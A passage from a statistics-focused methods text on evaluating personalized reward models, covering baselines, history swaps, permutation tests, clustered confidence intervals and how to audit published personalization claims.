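A personalized model can beat its baseline on new users and in later sessions without using anyone's preferences. It may have learned only which subjects a person asks about from that person's history, or it may be better for a reason unrelated to users, such as longer training. To find out where a gain comes from, a tester changes the information the model receives about each person and scores it on the same records each time.

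The table lists six comparisons, roughly from weakest to strongest. The last column applies them to the earlier example about short and long answers, where a model given nine of a person's records predicts 78.8% of their choices.

| Own history compared with | What the difference measures | What it leaves mixed | Difference in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained without history | The whole benefit of having a history | Taste, topics and labelling habits | 28.8 points |
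| A simple rule fitted to each person | What the model adds to the person's most obvious habit | Subtler personal tastes and better general scoring | 0 points |
| The same model with its history hidden | How much this model depends on a history | Lost information and the disruption of a missing input | 28.8 points |
| A random other user's history | How much a wrong history hurts | Taste, topics and the harm of misleading information | 28.8 points |
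| A similar user's history | What a similar person's records can't supply | Individual taste and leftover differences in topic | 5.8 points |
| A history assembled from several people's matching records | What closely matched records can't supply | Individual taste and the coherence of one person's records | 0 points |

### A model trained without history

Comparing the personalized model with a model without history gives the personalization gain. Both models should have the same training records, training time and tuning. The model without history often does surprisingly well, even on data researchers built to require personal information.

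Reward models can score well above chance on Personalized RewardBench without any information about the user. For each query in the benchmark, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered the points a particular user cared about and another that avoided them. The better reward models pick the right answer 70% to 75% of the time without user information, compared with 50% for guessing. Ma and colleagues explain that personal requirements overlap with what most people want. In one case, the user's list included communicating with a supervisor, which is sensible advice for anyone with that problem, and the rejected answer discussed technical matters instead.

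The answers also differ in general quality. Human raters gave the preferred answers average helpfulness scores of 4.89 to 4.97 on a five-point scale, depending on the subject area, and the rejected answers 4.30 to 4.55. Ma and colleagues treat the two groups as equally good, but a general reward model could learn to detect a gap of that size. Classifiers that used only stylistic features, such as sentence length and the frequency of common function words, were right 61% to 65% of the time.

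A score of 75% on this benchmark is therefore evidence of personalization only if the same model scores lower without the profile. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned five kinds of reward model with and without a written summary of the user, the summary raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with a larger base model, but often lowered it with a smaller one. For two of the five methods, the version labelled as having no profile still received other information about the user, so those comparisons measure only the effect of adding a summary, which is smaller than the effect of having any user history.

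Gemini-3-Flash scored 98% to 99% when it received the user's list of points, the same list used to write the answers. Ma and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap of more than 20 percentage points consists of truly personal preferences. That may be so, but Gemini's score doesn't show that any model could infer the list from a person's past questions.

A written persona can also add nothing. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested a language model judge that used a persona to choose between candidate texts. It achieved only 1% to 2% of the possible improvement over a random choice, and a judge without the persona did no worse.

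### A simple rule for each person

Beating a model that ignores user history doesn't show that a complicated model is worth having. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, make this point about apps that predict people's mood from phone data. They distinguish a population baseline, which guesses the same mood for everybody, from a personal baseline, which always guesses each person's usual mood. Mood differs a lot between people but little from day to day, so for some measures of mood, guessing each person's average explains over 80% of the variance in the population. An app that does this looks accurate but can't detect when someone's mood is worse than usual.

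DeMasi and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two public datasets, using phone location to predict daily stress or happiness. One had usable data from 15 students and the other from 31 people connected to a university. Models trained on each person's own data made far fewer errors than the population baseline. The researchers compared these models with the personal baseline by calculating user lift, which is the baseline's error minus the model's. On the three tasks that involved predicting whether someone was stressed or happy that day, average user lift was 0.1, 1.8 and −2.2 percentage points, none of them significantly above zero. With so few people, the tests could have missed a small benefit. The personal baseline also had a slight advantage, because it used each person's average over the whole study, including the days being predicted.

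They then reviewed published studies that predicted mood or stress from sensors, and found that only about 23% reported a personal baseline. Allgaier and Pryss (2024), in *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning*, predicted users' next questionnaire answers in seven health-app datasets. In some of them, repeating the user's last answer did at least as well as a random forest, though they hadn't tuned the forests.

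Preference pairs have no usual label to predict, because "first" and "second" depend only on the order of the answers. A tester can instead fit a rule to a property of the answers. If Ana chose the shorter answer in most of her adaptation records, the rule always predicts the shorter one. Similar rules can use the answer's position or the language model that wrote it. The tester should use the validation users to choose among the rules, and fit them only to records that the personalized model also receives.

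In the worked example, the length rule gets 78.8%, the same as the model, so user lift is zero even though the personalization gain is 28.8 points. Personalization still helps these users, but the company could provide it with a few lines of code. A position rule always predicts the side a person usually picks. If it reproduces most of the gain, the model has mostly learned a labelling habit.

The tester has to fit the length rule separately to each person. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the answer with more words was preferred in only 50.8% of 66,540 held-out pairs from the Community Alignment dataset, and concluded that length doesn't predict preference. But always picking the longer answer would also score 50% in the worked example, where length is the only thing anyone cares about.

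### Hiding the history or replacing it with someone else's

Training a second model without histories takes a lot of compute, so testers often keep the trained model and remove the history from its input. The drop in accuracy shows how much the model depends on the history, but part of the drop may occur because a model that received a history with every training example never learned to work without one. This matters less for a language model that reads past records in its prompt and was not trained on the task, because training did not make it depend on those records.

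Replacing a user's history with a random other user's keeps the usual format and length, unlike removing the history. But the replacement also has the wrong topics, so it can do more harm than an empty history. If a user who writes about football gets a cook's history, accuracy may fall because the history biases the model toward recipes.

A similar user's history reduces the difference in topic, but it can also remove part of the effect that the tester wants to measure. Suppose that similar users in the worked example share a person's taste 90% of the time. With a similar user's nine records, the model is right 0.9 × 78.83 + 0.1 × 21.17 = 73.06% of the time, only 5.8 points less than with the person's own. If the tester builds a history from people who all share the person's taste, the difference is zero, even though the model relies only on taste in every case. A small advantage over a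 similar user's history therefore means that other people's records would work almost as well. It doesn't show that the model ignores preferences.

### One news task under all the comparisons

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) applied nearly all of these comparisons to one older LaMP task, in which a model assigns a news article to one of 15 categories using the text of six of the user's other articles as history. A trained add-on compressed this history into eight vectors for an unchanged language model with three billion parameters. The test had 1,605 articles from 323 users, all of whom also appeared in the full training data.

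To find similar users, they converted each history into an average vector and paired users so that total similarity was as high as possible. They built each assembled history by choosing six articles from the 400 most similar ones by other people, one at a time, always picking the article that brought the average closest to the target. A stricter version also required each replacement article to have the same category as the original in that position. The table shows average accuracy over three training runs.

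| History | Accuracy | Advantage of own history |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | |
| Assembled, matched on text and categories | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| Assembled, matched on text | 78.2% | 1.2 points |
| None, in a model trained without history | 77.1% | 2.3 points |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| Hidden during the test only | 74.5% | 4.8 points |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 points |

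A researcher who tested only with random histories would report an effect of 10.1 points, although the correct history improves accuracy by only 2.3. The other 7.9 points (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding) arise because the wrong history makes the model less accurate than one with no history. Hiding the history also exaggerates its value, because a model trained without histories does 2.6 points better than one trained with them and tested without them.

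Romanova and colleagues then replaced the articles in each history with just their category names. The user's own six names gave 76.7% and a random user's gave 68.0%, so category names alone reproduce 86% of the 10.1-point gap. Yet 76.7% is slightly below the 77.1% of the model trained without history. Information that reproduces most of the penalty for a wrong history can therefore be worth nothing as an addition to a good baseline. (The model had never received bare category names in training, so better training might get more out of them.)

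The benefit of history also depended on whether it contained the right category. Showing the user's own history instead of hiding it added 9.7 points for the 850 articles whose category appeared among the six in the history, and subtracted 0.7 for the rest. Choosing the most common category in the history is right only 43.6% of the time, so the model wasn't just doing that. A personal baseline that always predicts the user's most frequent category in the training data is right 67.5% of the time without using the article, compared with 47.6% for always predicting the most common category overall.

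To test on new users, Romanova and colleagues split the 323 people in half, trained on each half in turn, and tested on both. Accuracy with the user's own history was 78.4% for known users and 73.8% for new ones. The table gives the advantage of the user's own history in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Own history compared with | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden history | 3.7 [1.7, 5.6] | 0.8 [−0.7, 2.3] |
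| Random user's | 11.0 [8.0, 14.1] | 7.9 [5.4, 10.4] |
| Similar user's | 3.2 [0.9, 5.7] | 0.65 [−1.1, 2.2] |
| Assembled, matched on text | 0.6 [−0.6, 2.0] | 0.4 [−0.6, 1.5] |
| Assembled, matched on text and categories | −0.1 [−1.2, 1.0] | −0.4 [−1.5, 0.5] |

For new users, only the comparison with random histories shows a clear effect, and nearly all of that effect is harm from the wrong history. The advantage over a similar user's history falls from 3.2 points for known users to 0.65 for new ones, and the interval for new users includes zero. The fall itself is uncertain because the two intervals overlap. If it is real, one explanation is that histories help the model recognize known users and recall which categories they write about. Nobody trained a model without history on these halves, so the gain from personalization for new users is unknown. If such a model again did 2.6 points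 better than the one with its history hidden, new users would be better off without personalization.

Another experiment fits the recognition explanation. Romanova and colleagues trained a model after replacing each user's history with that of a similar person, always the same one. Its accuracy was 78.9%, almost as high as that of the model trained on real histories. When they gave it the users' own histories, accuracy fell to 76.1%. A borrowed history that never changes can identify the user, as an ID number would. But the model may instead have learned from the content of the borrowed articles, and this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

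Romanova and colleagues also checked whether a few users received most of the benefit. The tenth of users with the largest effects, compared with random histories, accounted for 51% of the total. The Gini coefficient of the effects (0 if everyone has the same effect and close to 1 if one person has all of it) was 0.761. But each user had only about five test articles. When the researchers gave every user results drawn at random from the whole group, so that nobody really benefited more than anyone else, the coefficient was 0.758, which means chance would produce about the same concentration. Effects varied slightly more between users than chance predicts, but five articles per user are too few to show who benefits.

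These results come from a retired task, with histories cut to six articles and a label that describes an article's subject more than a reader's taste. Matching on text and category doesn't control for style or preferences, and the intervals for new users don't rule out modest benefits. Small differences between separately trained models are unreliable, since repeating one training run with identical settings changed accuracy by one point. The 2.3-point gain is somewhat more reliable because it was between 2.1 and 2.6 in all three runs.

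On four other LaMP tasks, the user's own history was hardly better than a random one. In a single run on movie tagging with new users, accuracy was 50.0% with their own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with none. The user's own history beat no history by 4.9 points but a random user's history by only 0.4, so comparing it only with no history would overstate the gain from personalization.

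### Reward models and purchases

Eldagla and colleagues applied the other-user comparison to preference data. Their reward model adds an individual adjustment for each person to a shared set of weights, so testers can swap fitted weights between people instead of text. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, a person's own weights predicted their held-out choices no better than those of a randomly chosen other user. Removing every individual adjustment changed accuracy on Community Alignment by less than a tenth of a point, even though the median user there had 225 pairs, far more than most products will collect from a new user.

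They also adapted the model to 60 new users from Community Alignment. Compared with using the shared weights alone, adapting to five pairs from each person lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and adapting to 50 pairs lowered it by 0.5 points. The shared weights still beat the original pretrained reward model by 2.9 points on these users. If a developer used the pretrained model as the baseline, that improvement would look like personalization, even though everyone had the same weights.

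A check may find nothing because the method is too weak to detect personal preferences. To test for this, Eldagla and colleagues ran the method on simulated users with strong, differing tastes, where each user's own weights beat another user's by about 40 points. They also planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with only 15 pairs per person. The method can therefore find strong differences between people, but it may miss weak ones or those that its fixed representation of the answers doesn't capture. The null result is compatible with the gains of 0.5 to 2 points that other methods achieved on PRISM.

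Bose and colleagues reported gains of 7 to 10 points for LoRe, but Eldagla and colleagues found an error in its released code. The code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could classify nearly every pair correctly from the brackets alone. Accuracy on held-out pairs was about 98% with the error and 59% after Eldagla and colleagues fixed it. They say that private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the error affected the published figures. The reported gains are therefore poor evidence for personalization, and the error may explain why Cai and colleagues measured much lower accuracy for LoRe. Holding out users or later sessions can't reveal this kind of error, because the brackets appear in everyone's records. Swapping users' weights can reveal it, because a model that relies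 on the brackets does equally well with any user's weights.

Shopping data gives a different result. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify the product a person bought among others that person had viewed. The models had no training on the task, so their accuracy without a history is a reasonable baseline.

| History given to the model | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
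|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 79.3% | 83.1% | 79.5% |
| Another user's | 67.7% | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| None, only the search query | 68.3% | 70.8% | 69.1% |

A person's own history adds 10 to 12 points here, and a stranger's history does little harm. But Yang and colleagues matched the borrowed histories only on length. A person's own history covers the 60 days up to their search, so someone about to buy face cream may have spent the previous week watching videos about it. Borrowing histories from people shopping for the same kind of product would show how much of the gain comes from longer-standing taste.

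### Shuffling a person's own ratings

Another way to control for topic is to keep a person's history and scramble only their opinions. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (Gupta, 2026) gave two language models 24 of a person's ratings and asked them to predict that person's ratings of other items, on a scale from 1 to 5. It used one dataset of coat ratings and one of film ratings, with 200 test users in each. For comparison, Gupta randomly shuffled each person's 24 ratings among the 24 items. The items and the person's average rating stayed the same, but the history no longer showed which items the person liked. The table gives the average error in rating points.

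| Information given to the model | Coats, Qwen | Coats, Phi | Films, Qwen | Films, Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.694 | 1.236 | 1.029 | 0.986 |
| Shuffled ratings | 1.218 | 1.115 | 0.957 | 0.950 |
| Memory written from the ratings | 1.158 | 1.059 | not tested | not tested |
| Correct ratings | 1.074 | 0.910 | 0.937 | 0.921 |

For coats, the correct history reduced Qwen's error by 0.62 and the shuffled one reduced it by 0.48, so more than three quarters of the benefit didn't depend on which coats the person liked. Some of the benefit came from correcting a poor default, because Qwen without a history did worse than always answering 3 (an error of 1.236). Correct ratings were still clearly better than shuffled ones for both models on coats. On films, the differences were only 0.020 and 0.029, and their intervals included zero. The models were given only each film's genres, so there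 was less to learn.

A personal baseline that always predicts the person's median rating again did well, with an error of 0.923 for coats and 0.817 for films. Phi was the only model to beat it, and only on coats, where its error was 0.013 lower.

The written memories came from Mem0, an open-source system that uses a language model to turn a person's records into notes. Using the notes gave lower error than using no history, but higher error than using the original ratings, by 0.084 for Qwen and 0.149 for Phi. Comparing the notes only with no history would have shown the improvement but not the information lost in writing them.

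Gupta cautions that correct ratings may do better than shuffled ones because some coats are popular with everyone, so the difference isn't purely personal taste. Gupta also notes that a difference near zero doesn't prove that a model ignores the ratings, since they may help some users and harm others.

Format errors can also make a model seem to gain from personalization. Phi gave unusable output for 59 of the 200 film users when it had no history, but for one when it had the correct ratings. Gupta counted each failure as a prediction of 3 for every film. Romanova and colleagues found that a faulty program for reading model output had lowered one model's accuracy by 4.5 points and left another's unchanged. Testers should compare the share of valid outputs under every condition.

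Lower rating error may not make a reward model any better at ranking items. Gupta describes a predictor that learns only each person's average rating. In a simple example, it halves the error but still orders two items correctly only half the time, because it gives both the same score.

For preference pairs, a tester can keep a person's prompts and answers but shuffle the labels that mark whether the person chose the first or second answer. This preserves the topics and how often the person chose each position. If accuracy stays the same, the model wasn't learning from the choices. If accuracy falls, part of the drop may be because the shuffled choices are more erratic than those of any person in the training data.

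### A permutation test for histories

The swaps so far give each person one replacement history. A permutation test reassigns histories many times to check whether people's own histories work better than expected by chance. It keeps the trained model fixed, unlike the diagnosis-shuffling test in digital health, which retrains the classifier after each shuffle.

1. Choose new users, give each a history with the same number of records, and set aside separate scoring records.
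2. Put users with similar histories into groups, for instance by topic and language.
3. Measure the average accuracy when everyone has their own history. Call it T₀.
4. Randomly reassign whole histories among the users in each group, and measure the average accuracy again.
5. Repeat step 4 B times and calculate p = (1 + the number of reassignments with accuracy of at least T₀) / (1 + B).

The null hypothesis is that histories are interchangeable within each group, so the model predicts a person's choices no better from their own history than from that of anyone else in the group. If that is true, T₀ is one more draw from the same distribution as the reassigned scores, and a p-value below 0.05 will occur at most 5% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which uses similar tests for a different purpose, explains that the formula adds 1 to the numerator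 and denominator because the actual arrangement is one of those that chance could have produced. The p-value can therefore never be zero.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe form a group, each with ten scoring records. Ana and Chloe like short answers and Ben likes long ones. The table shows how many choices the model predicts correctly when given each history.

| Person predicted | Ana's history | Ben's history | Chloe's history |
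|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Ben | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Chloe | 7 | 5 | 8 |

With their own histories, the total is 8 + 7 + 8 = 23. If Ana and Chloe exchange histories, it is 21, and the other four arrangements give 16 to 18. The real arrangement has the highest total of the six, so p is 1/6, the lowest value possible with three people. A test needs many groups for a convincing result. The makeup of the groups also matters, because if everyone in a group had the same taste, exchanging histories would barely lower the total, and the test might find no effect in a model that relies entirely on taste.

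Random reassignment must be able to leave people with their own history, because the formula for p requires every arrangement to be possible. Romanova and colleagues excluded that outcome from their swaps, which is sensible for measuring the effect of a wrong history. The tester should also move each person's history as a whole, because shuffling separate records would treat one person's choices as if they came from many people.

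The test takes fairly little compute. Pairing each of 240 test users with every history in their group of ten gives 2,400 combinations. If each user has nine scoring records, the model makes 21,600 predictions, and the tester can then run thousands of reassignments by adding up the stored results. For a model such as LoRe, the tester fits each user's weights once and swaps them between users.

A low p-value shows that the model gets something from a person's own history that it can't get from the histories of others in the group. That could be taste, a remaining difference in topic or a labelling habit, and the test doesn't distinguish between them. If the users were in the training data, the model could also be recognizing them, which is why the first step requires new users. The p-value also doesn't measure the benefit of personalization, because the model may do better with the right history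 only because wrong histories harm its performance. The tester still needs to measure the gain over a model trained without history.

A high p-value may only mean that the test is too weak. To check, the tester can plant a known preference, as Eldagla and colleagues did. They relabelled the records in each group so that half the users usually chose the shorter answer and the other half usually chose the longer one. If the test doesn't detect even that, either the model can't learn from so few records or the test needs more users.

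## Error bars, reporting and judging a published result

The number of people in a test usually limits its precision more than the number of records does. If a reward model has misjudged a user's taste, it gets many of that user's records wrong, so their hundredth record adds less information than the first record from someone new. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) similarly departs from standard learning theory because preference data from several users aren't independent draws from one distribution.

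### The design effect

Let c be 1 when the model predicts a record correctly and 0 when it doesn't. At accuracy p, the variance of c is σ² = p(1 − p). Suppose there are G test users with m records each, and that the values of c for any two records from the same user have correlation ρ. The sum of one user's m results has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

because it contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. Dividing by m² gives the variance of that user's measured accuracy. Averaging over G independent users divides it by G:

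variance of overall accuracy = σ²/(Gm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the records were independent, the variance would be σ²/(Gm). The factor in brackets is the design effect. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) uses it to plan medical trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment. Dividing the number of records by the design effect gives the effective number of records.

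With 40 users, 100 records each, an accuracy of 70% and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 4,000 records give as much information as about 672 independent ones. The 95% interval is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/4,000) = 1.4 points either way if the tester ignores that records are grouped by user, and 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/672) = 3.5 points if the tester accounts for it. The table shows other ways to collect data with the same ρ.

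| Users | Records each | Design effect | Effective records | 95% interval around 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 5.95 | 672 | ±3.5 points |
| 40 | 1,000 | 50.95 | 785 | ±3.2 points |
| 80 | 50 | 3.45 | 1,159 | ±2.6 points |
| 400 | 10 | 1.45 | 2,759 | ±1.7 points |
| 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 4,000 | ±1.4 points |

Collecting ten times as many records from the same 40 people barely narrows the interval. The effective number of records stays below G/ρ, which is 800 here, however many each person supplies. With one record per person, the design effect disappears. Ma and colleagues could reasonably treat the 767 to 1,074 pairs in each subject area of Personalized RewardBench as independent, because each pair comes from a different user. Their intervals were 2.7 to 3.6 points either way.

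Even a ρ of 0.05 means that users' true accuracies have a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.21), or about 10 percentage points. In the worked example about short and long answers, ρ is about 0.04 when the model has nine records from each person, because it predicts the wrong taste for only 2% of users. With three records, it predicts the wrong taste for about 10% of them, and ρ rises to 0.17. A test of newcomers may therefore need more people than a test of users with long histories.

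Measured values in other fields vary widely. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, calculated ρ for 112 characteristics of patients at 73 medical practices. The median was 0.0185, but for whether a patient's kidney test was up to date it was 0.288. That measurement covered 8,808 patients and had a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 if the patients had been independent. A reward-model tester can estimate ρ from V, the variance of the users' measured accuracies:

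ρ ≈ (mV/σ² − 1)/(m − 1)

If 40 users with 100 records each have accuracies with a standard deviation of 11.2 points around 70%, ρ is about 0.05.

### Error bars for a gain

To calculate a confidence interval for a personalization gain, the tester calculates a difference d for each record, which is 1 if only the personalized model is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The gain is the average of d, and the ρ in the design effect becomes the correlation between the d values of two records from the same user. This ρ can be much smaller or larger than the ρ for accuracy. It is smaller, for example, when some users are harder to predict than others but equally hard for both models, because accuracy then varies across users and the gain doesn't.

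Suppose personalization raises accuracy by 20 points for half of 40 users and lowers it by 14 points for the other half. The average gain is 3 points. If only one of the two models is right on a fifth of the records, ρ for the differences is about 0.15. With 100 records per user, the interval extends 5.4 points either side of the average, so the test doesn't show whether personalization would help another group of users on average.

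Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that doesn't require equal numbers of records or a separate estimate of ρ. For n records with average difference d̄,

standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ over users of [Σ over that user's records of (d − d̄)]² )

The formula accounts for correlation by summing each user's errors before squaring, so errors in the same direction add up. Miller applied the equivalent formula for a single model to DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Miller also recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates paired and clustered intervals for model evaluations.

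### Resampling users

The bootstrap estimates a confidence interval by resampling the test data. It has to draw whole users rather than individual records, because drawing records would treat those from the same user as independent.

1. Run both trained models on every test record, and store the user and whether each model was right.
2. From the G test users, draw G at random with replacement. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
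3. Include all the records of each user drawn, and repeat them if the user appears more than once.
4. Calculate the gain on these records, using the same kind of average as in the reported result.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 10,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the gains as the 95% interval.

*ObGynLongBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical decisions, resamples patients in the same way to put an interval around each model's accuracy.

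In step 4, the tester can average over records or first calculate each user's gain and then average over users. Averaging over records gives heavy users more weight, which also makes the result less precise. Rutterford and colleagues give a version of the design effect for groups of unequal size:

1 + [(CV² + 1)m̄ − 1]ρ

Here m̄ is the average number of records per user, and CV is the standard deviation of that number divided by m̄. If the 40 users still average 100 records but CV is 1, the effective number of records falls from 672 to 365, and the interval around 70% widens to 4.7 points either way. Averaging over users avoids giving heavy users extra weight, and the standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the users' gains divided by √G. But someone with two test records then counts as much as someone with 200, which adds noise. Reporting both averages takes little extra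 work, and a large difference between them means heavy and light users benefit differently.

Neither average is trustworthy with very few people. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that the usual intervals can be unreliable when a few groups are much larger than the others. The Reddit TL;DR tests of LoRe, Meta Reward Modeling and VRF used only 20 new users. If ρ for accuracy is 0.05, even unlimited records from 20 people give no more information than 400 independent records, so an accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of at least 4.5 points. The interval for a gain could be narrower, but checking that requires the per-user differences.

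Users also aren't independent when they judge the same answers, because an unusual prompt can make the model mispredict all of their preferences. MacKinnon and colleagues describe two-way clustering for such cases. For preference data, this means adding the variance clustered by user to the variance clustered by item, then subtracting the variance clustered by user-item pair, which the sum would otherwise count twice.

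Simulated users can also share profiles. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) tests a tutoring assistant on simulated students, and in one test the students have only eight distinct profiles. The main interval resamples students within each profile, so it describes how well the method works for those eight profiles. For a claim about new kinds of student, the sample size is closer to eight than to the number of students, and the paper gives a separate range that resamples both profiles and students.

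### What can still go wrong after a user-disjoint split

*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* examines studies that already keep each person's records on one side of the train/test split. In its main simulation, 20, 40 or 80 people each supply 8 to 30 records, and their diagnoses are unrelated to their measurements, so any claim to have detected a diagnosis is false. The simulation compares four ways of deciding whether the result beats chance, using the same classifier and user-disjoint cross-validation for each. Each method should raise a false alarm 5% of the time.

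| How the researcher tests the result | False alarms, 20 people | 40 people | 80 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that treats records as independent | 70.0% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Bootstrap over records | 67.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Bootstrap over people | 15.0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Permutation test that repeats the whole analysis | 10.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

Adding people doesn't reduce false alarms for a researcher who counts records. Resampling people removes most of them. Some remain because the bootstrap uses stored scores and ignores the uncertainty from fitting the classifiers. In cross-validation, each person's score comes from a classifier trained on most of the other people. The simulation had only 40 to 60 runs per cell, so the rates are uncertain. For example, the 10.0% in the last row has an interval from 3% to 24%.

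The permutation test shuffles diagnoses among people, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues did, but it starts from a user-disjoint split. After each shuffle, it repeats every step that uses the diagnoses, including dividing people into folds, tuning the classifier and choosing among classifiers. The p-value formula is the same as in the permutation test for histories.

The shuffling test can stop protecting against false alarms if it leaves out the choice of classifier. In a second simulation with 40 people and no real effect, the researcher picked the best of eight classifiers. Shuffling the diagnoses only after that choice gave false alarms in 24.0% of runs, compared with 4.0% when the test repeated the choice after each shuffle. With only one classifier, both versions gave 6.7%. Each figure comes from 25 to 30 runs.

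The paper then applies the test to two real datasets. Wrist-sensor data distinguished 23 people with depression from 32 without it at an AUC of 0.928, higher than in any of 201 shuffles (p = 0.005). Phone data from 38 students, seven of whom had high depression scores, gave an AUC of 0.636, and 9 of 57 shuffles did at least as well (p = 0.17). The classifier identified only one of those seven students. Six different ways of dividing the students into folds gave AUCs that spanned 0.194, with a median of 0.712, so the reported 0.636 depended partly on which division was used.

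Preference data has no single label per person to shuffle, but a permutation test that reassigns histories should still repeat any selection based on the test users' scores. If a developer used those scores to pick the best of eight personalization methods, the developer should pick the best of the eight again after each reassignment. This can be done from stored predictions, without retraining.

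A bootstrap over users is safer when a developer trains one model and tests it on a separate group, because the test users had no part in the training. The interval then applies only to that trained model and doesn't cover variation from using other training users or another random seed. For its main tutoring comparisons, *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* resamples seeds and users independently, which covers variation between training runs. According to the paper, this still doesn't simulate a different population of earlier users for the model to learn from.

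### Telling which split a paper used

Saeb and colleagues reviewed digital health papers and used explicit signs to classify how each one split its data. A paper counted as subject-wise if it used that term or "leave-one-subject-out", if it stated that test subjects weren't in the training data, or if the subject numbers in the training and test sets didn't overlap. It counted as record-wise if it divided the whole dataset at random, if it had more folds than subjects, or if subject numbers appeared in both sets. If a paper showed none of these signs, they labelled its split "unknown" and left the paper out.

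The rules need some changes for reward models:

| Sign in the paper, code or data | What the test covers |
|---|---|
| The paper states that no test user was in training, or the user numbers don't overlap | New users, though the reader still has to find k |
| All pairs divided at random, or more folds than users | Known users, same period |
| The same user numbers in training and test, with a date cutoff | Known users, later sessions |
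| Each test user has a vector learned in training, and the paper describes no way to add people | Known users |
| None of these | Unknown |

Neither the word "unseen" nor the use of a dataset's official test set shows that the test users were new. "Unseen" can refer to prompts, and the same people may have labelled both the training and test sets. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) uses a version of Reddit TL;DR in which 53 people labelled the training part and 63 labelled the test part, including 40 who labelled both. When the split is unknown, a cautious reader will treat the score as one for known users.

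### What a report must state

A reader can judge a personalization result if the report gives:

- the target, meaning known or new users and the same period or later, with k and anything else the model receives about a person
- what the split kept together (records, conversations or people), any cutoff date, and which steps the developer fitted before splitting
- the numbers of users and records in training, validation and test, the spread of records per test user, and how many people each filter removed
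- how many test records share a prompt or pair of answers with training
- the accuracy of a baseline trained on the same records, and the gain with an interval that accounts for users
- whether the averages are over records or people, how many settings the developer compared, and whose records decided among them

### Auditing one claim

Suppose a paper reports that personalization raised accuracy from 62% to 70% on 10,000 preference pairs from 50 annotators, split 80/20 at random. The random split suggests that nearly all the test users were also in the training data, since an annotator with 200 pairs would have about 160 in training and 40 in the test. The paper gives the numbers of people and pairs but no confidence interval, no dates and no information about conversations.

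To estimate an interval, suppose that only the personalized model is right on 16% of the 2,000 test pairs and only the baseline on 8%. The variance of d is then 0.24 − 0.08² = 0.2336. Treating the pairs as independent gives an interval of 8 ± 2.1 points, which is adequate if the claim concerns only these 50 people. For a claim about other annotators who would also supply 160 training pairs each, the interval has to account for differences between people. With ρ = 0.05 for the differences, the design effect is 2.95 and the interval widens to 8 ± 3.6 points, or 4.4 to 11.6. The interval would include zero only if ρ were above 0.34, which would mean users' true gains had a standard deviation of about 28 points.

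The result therefore shows only that the personalized model predicts more of these annotators' missing labels than the baseline does, which is useful to a team completing the dataset. It doesn't estimate performance for new users or later sessions. It also doesn't show that the 8 points come from taste, since they could come from overlap between the training and test conversations. If each conversation contains five comparisons, 99.8% of the test pairs have at least one other pair from the same conversation in training.

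Four reruns would settle most of this, starting with the cheapest:

1. Score each annotator's test pairs with another annotator's vector and with the model's shared part alone, as Eldagla and colleagues did. If accuracy stays near 70%, the gain doesn't come from anything individual.
2. Split the same annotators' data by whole conversations. If the gain falls from 8 points to 3, most of it depended on neighboring pairs.
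3. Train on everything before one date and test on later conversations. This estimates the gain for current users after a release.
4. Hold out ten annotators at a time, refit everything on the other 40, and measure the gain with 0, 5 and 20 adaptation pairs. This estimates the gain for new users.

A company about to open its assistant to the public needs the last rerun most, but 50 annotators may be too few for a clear answer. With 100 scoring pairs from each, the same variance and ρ = 0.05, the interval is ±3.3 points. That is probably somewhat too narrow, because the five models share training users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 122 annotators. Doubling the scoring pairs to 200 each would only reduce that to about 112.

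Shashidhar and colleagues started with the 40 Reddit TL;DR workers who appeared in both original parts of the dataset. They took 21 of them, divided them into two groups according to learned vectors, and trained a reward model for each group, using 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. The model for everyone scored 52.1%, and the group models scored 53.2% and 52.7%. Because they had removed every worker who wasn't in both parts, the experiment can't show how well the method works for new users.

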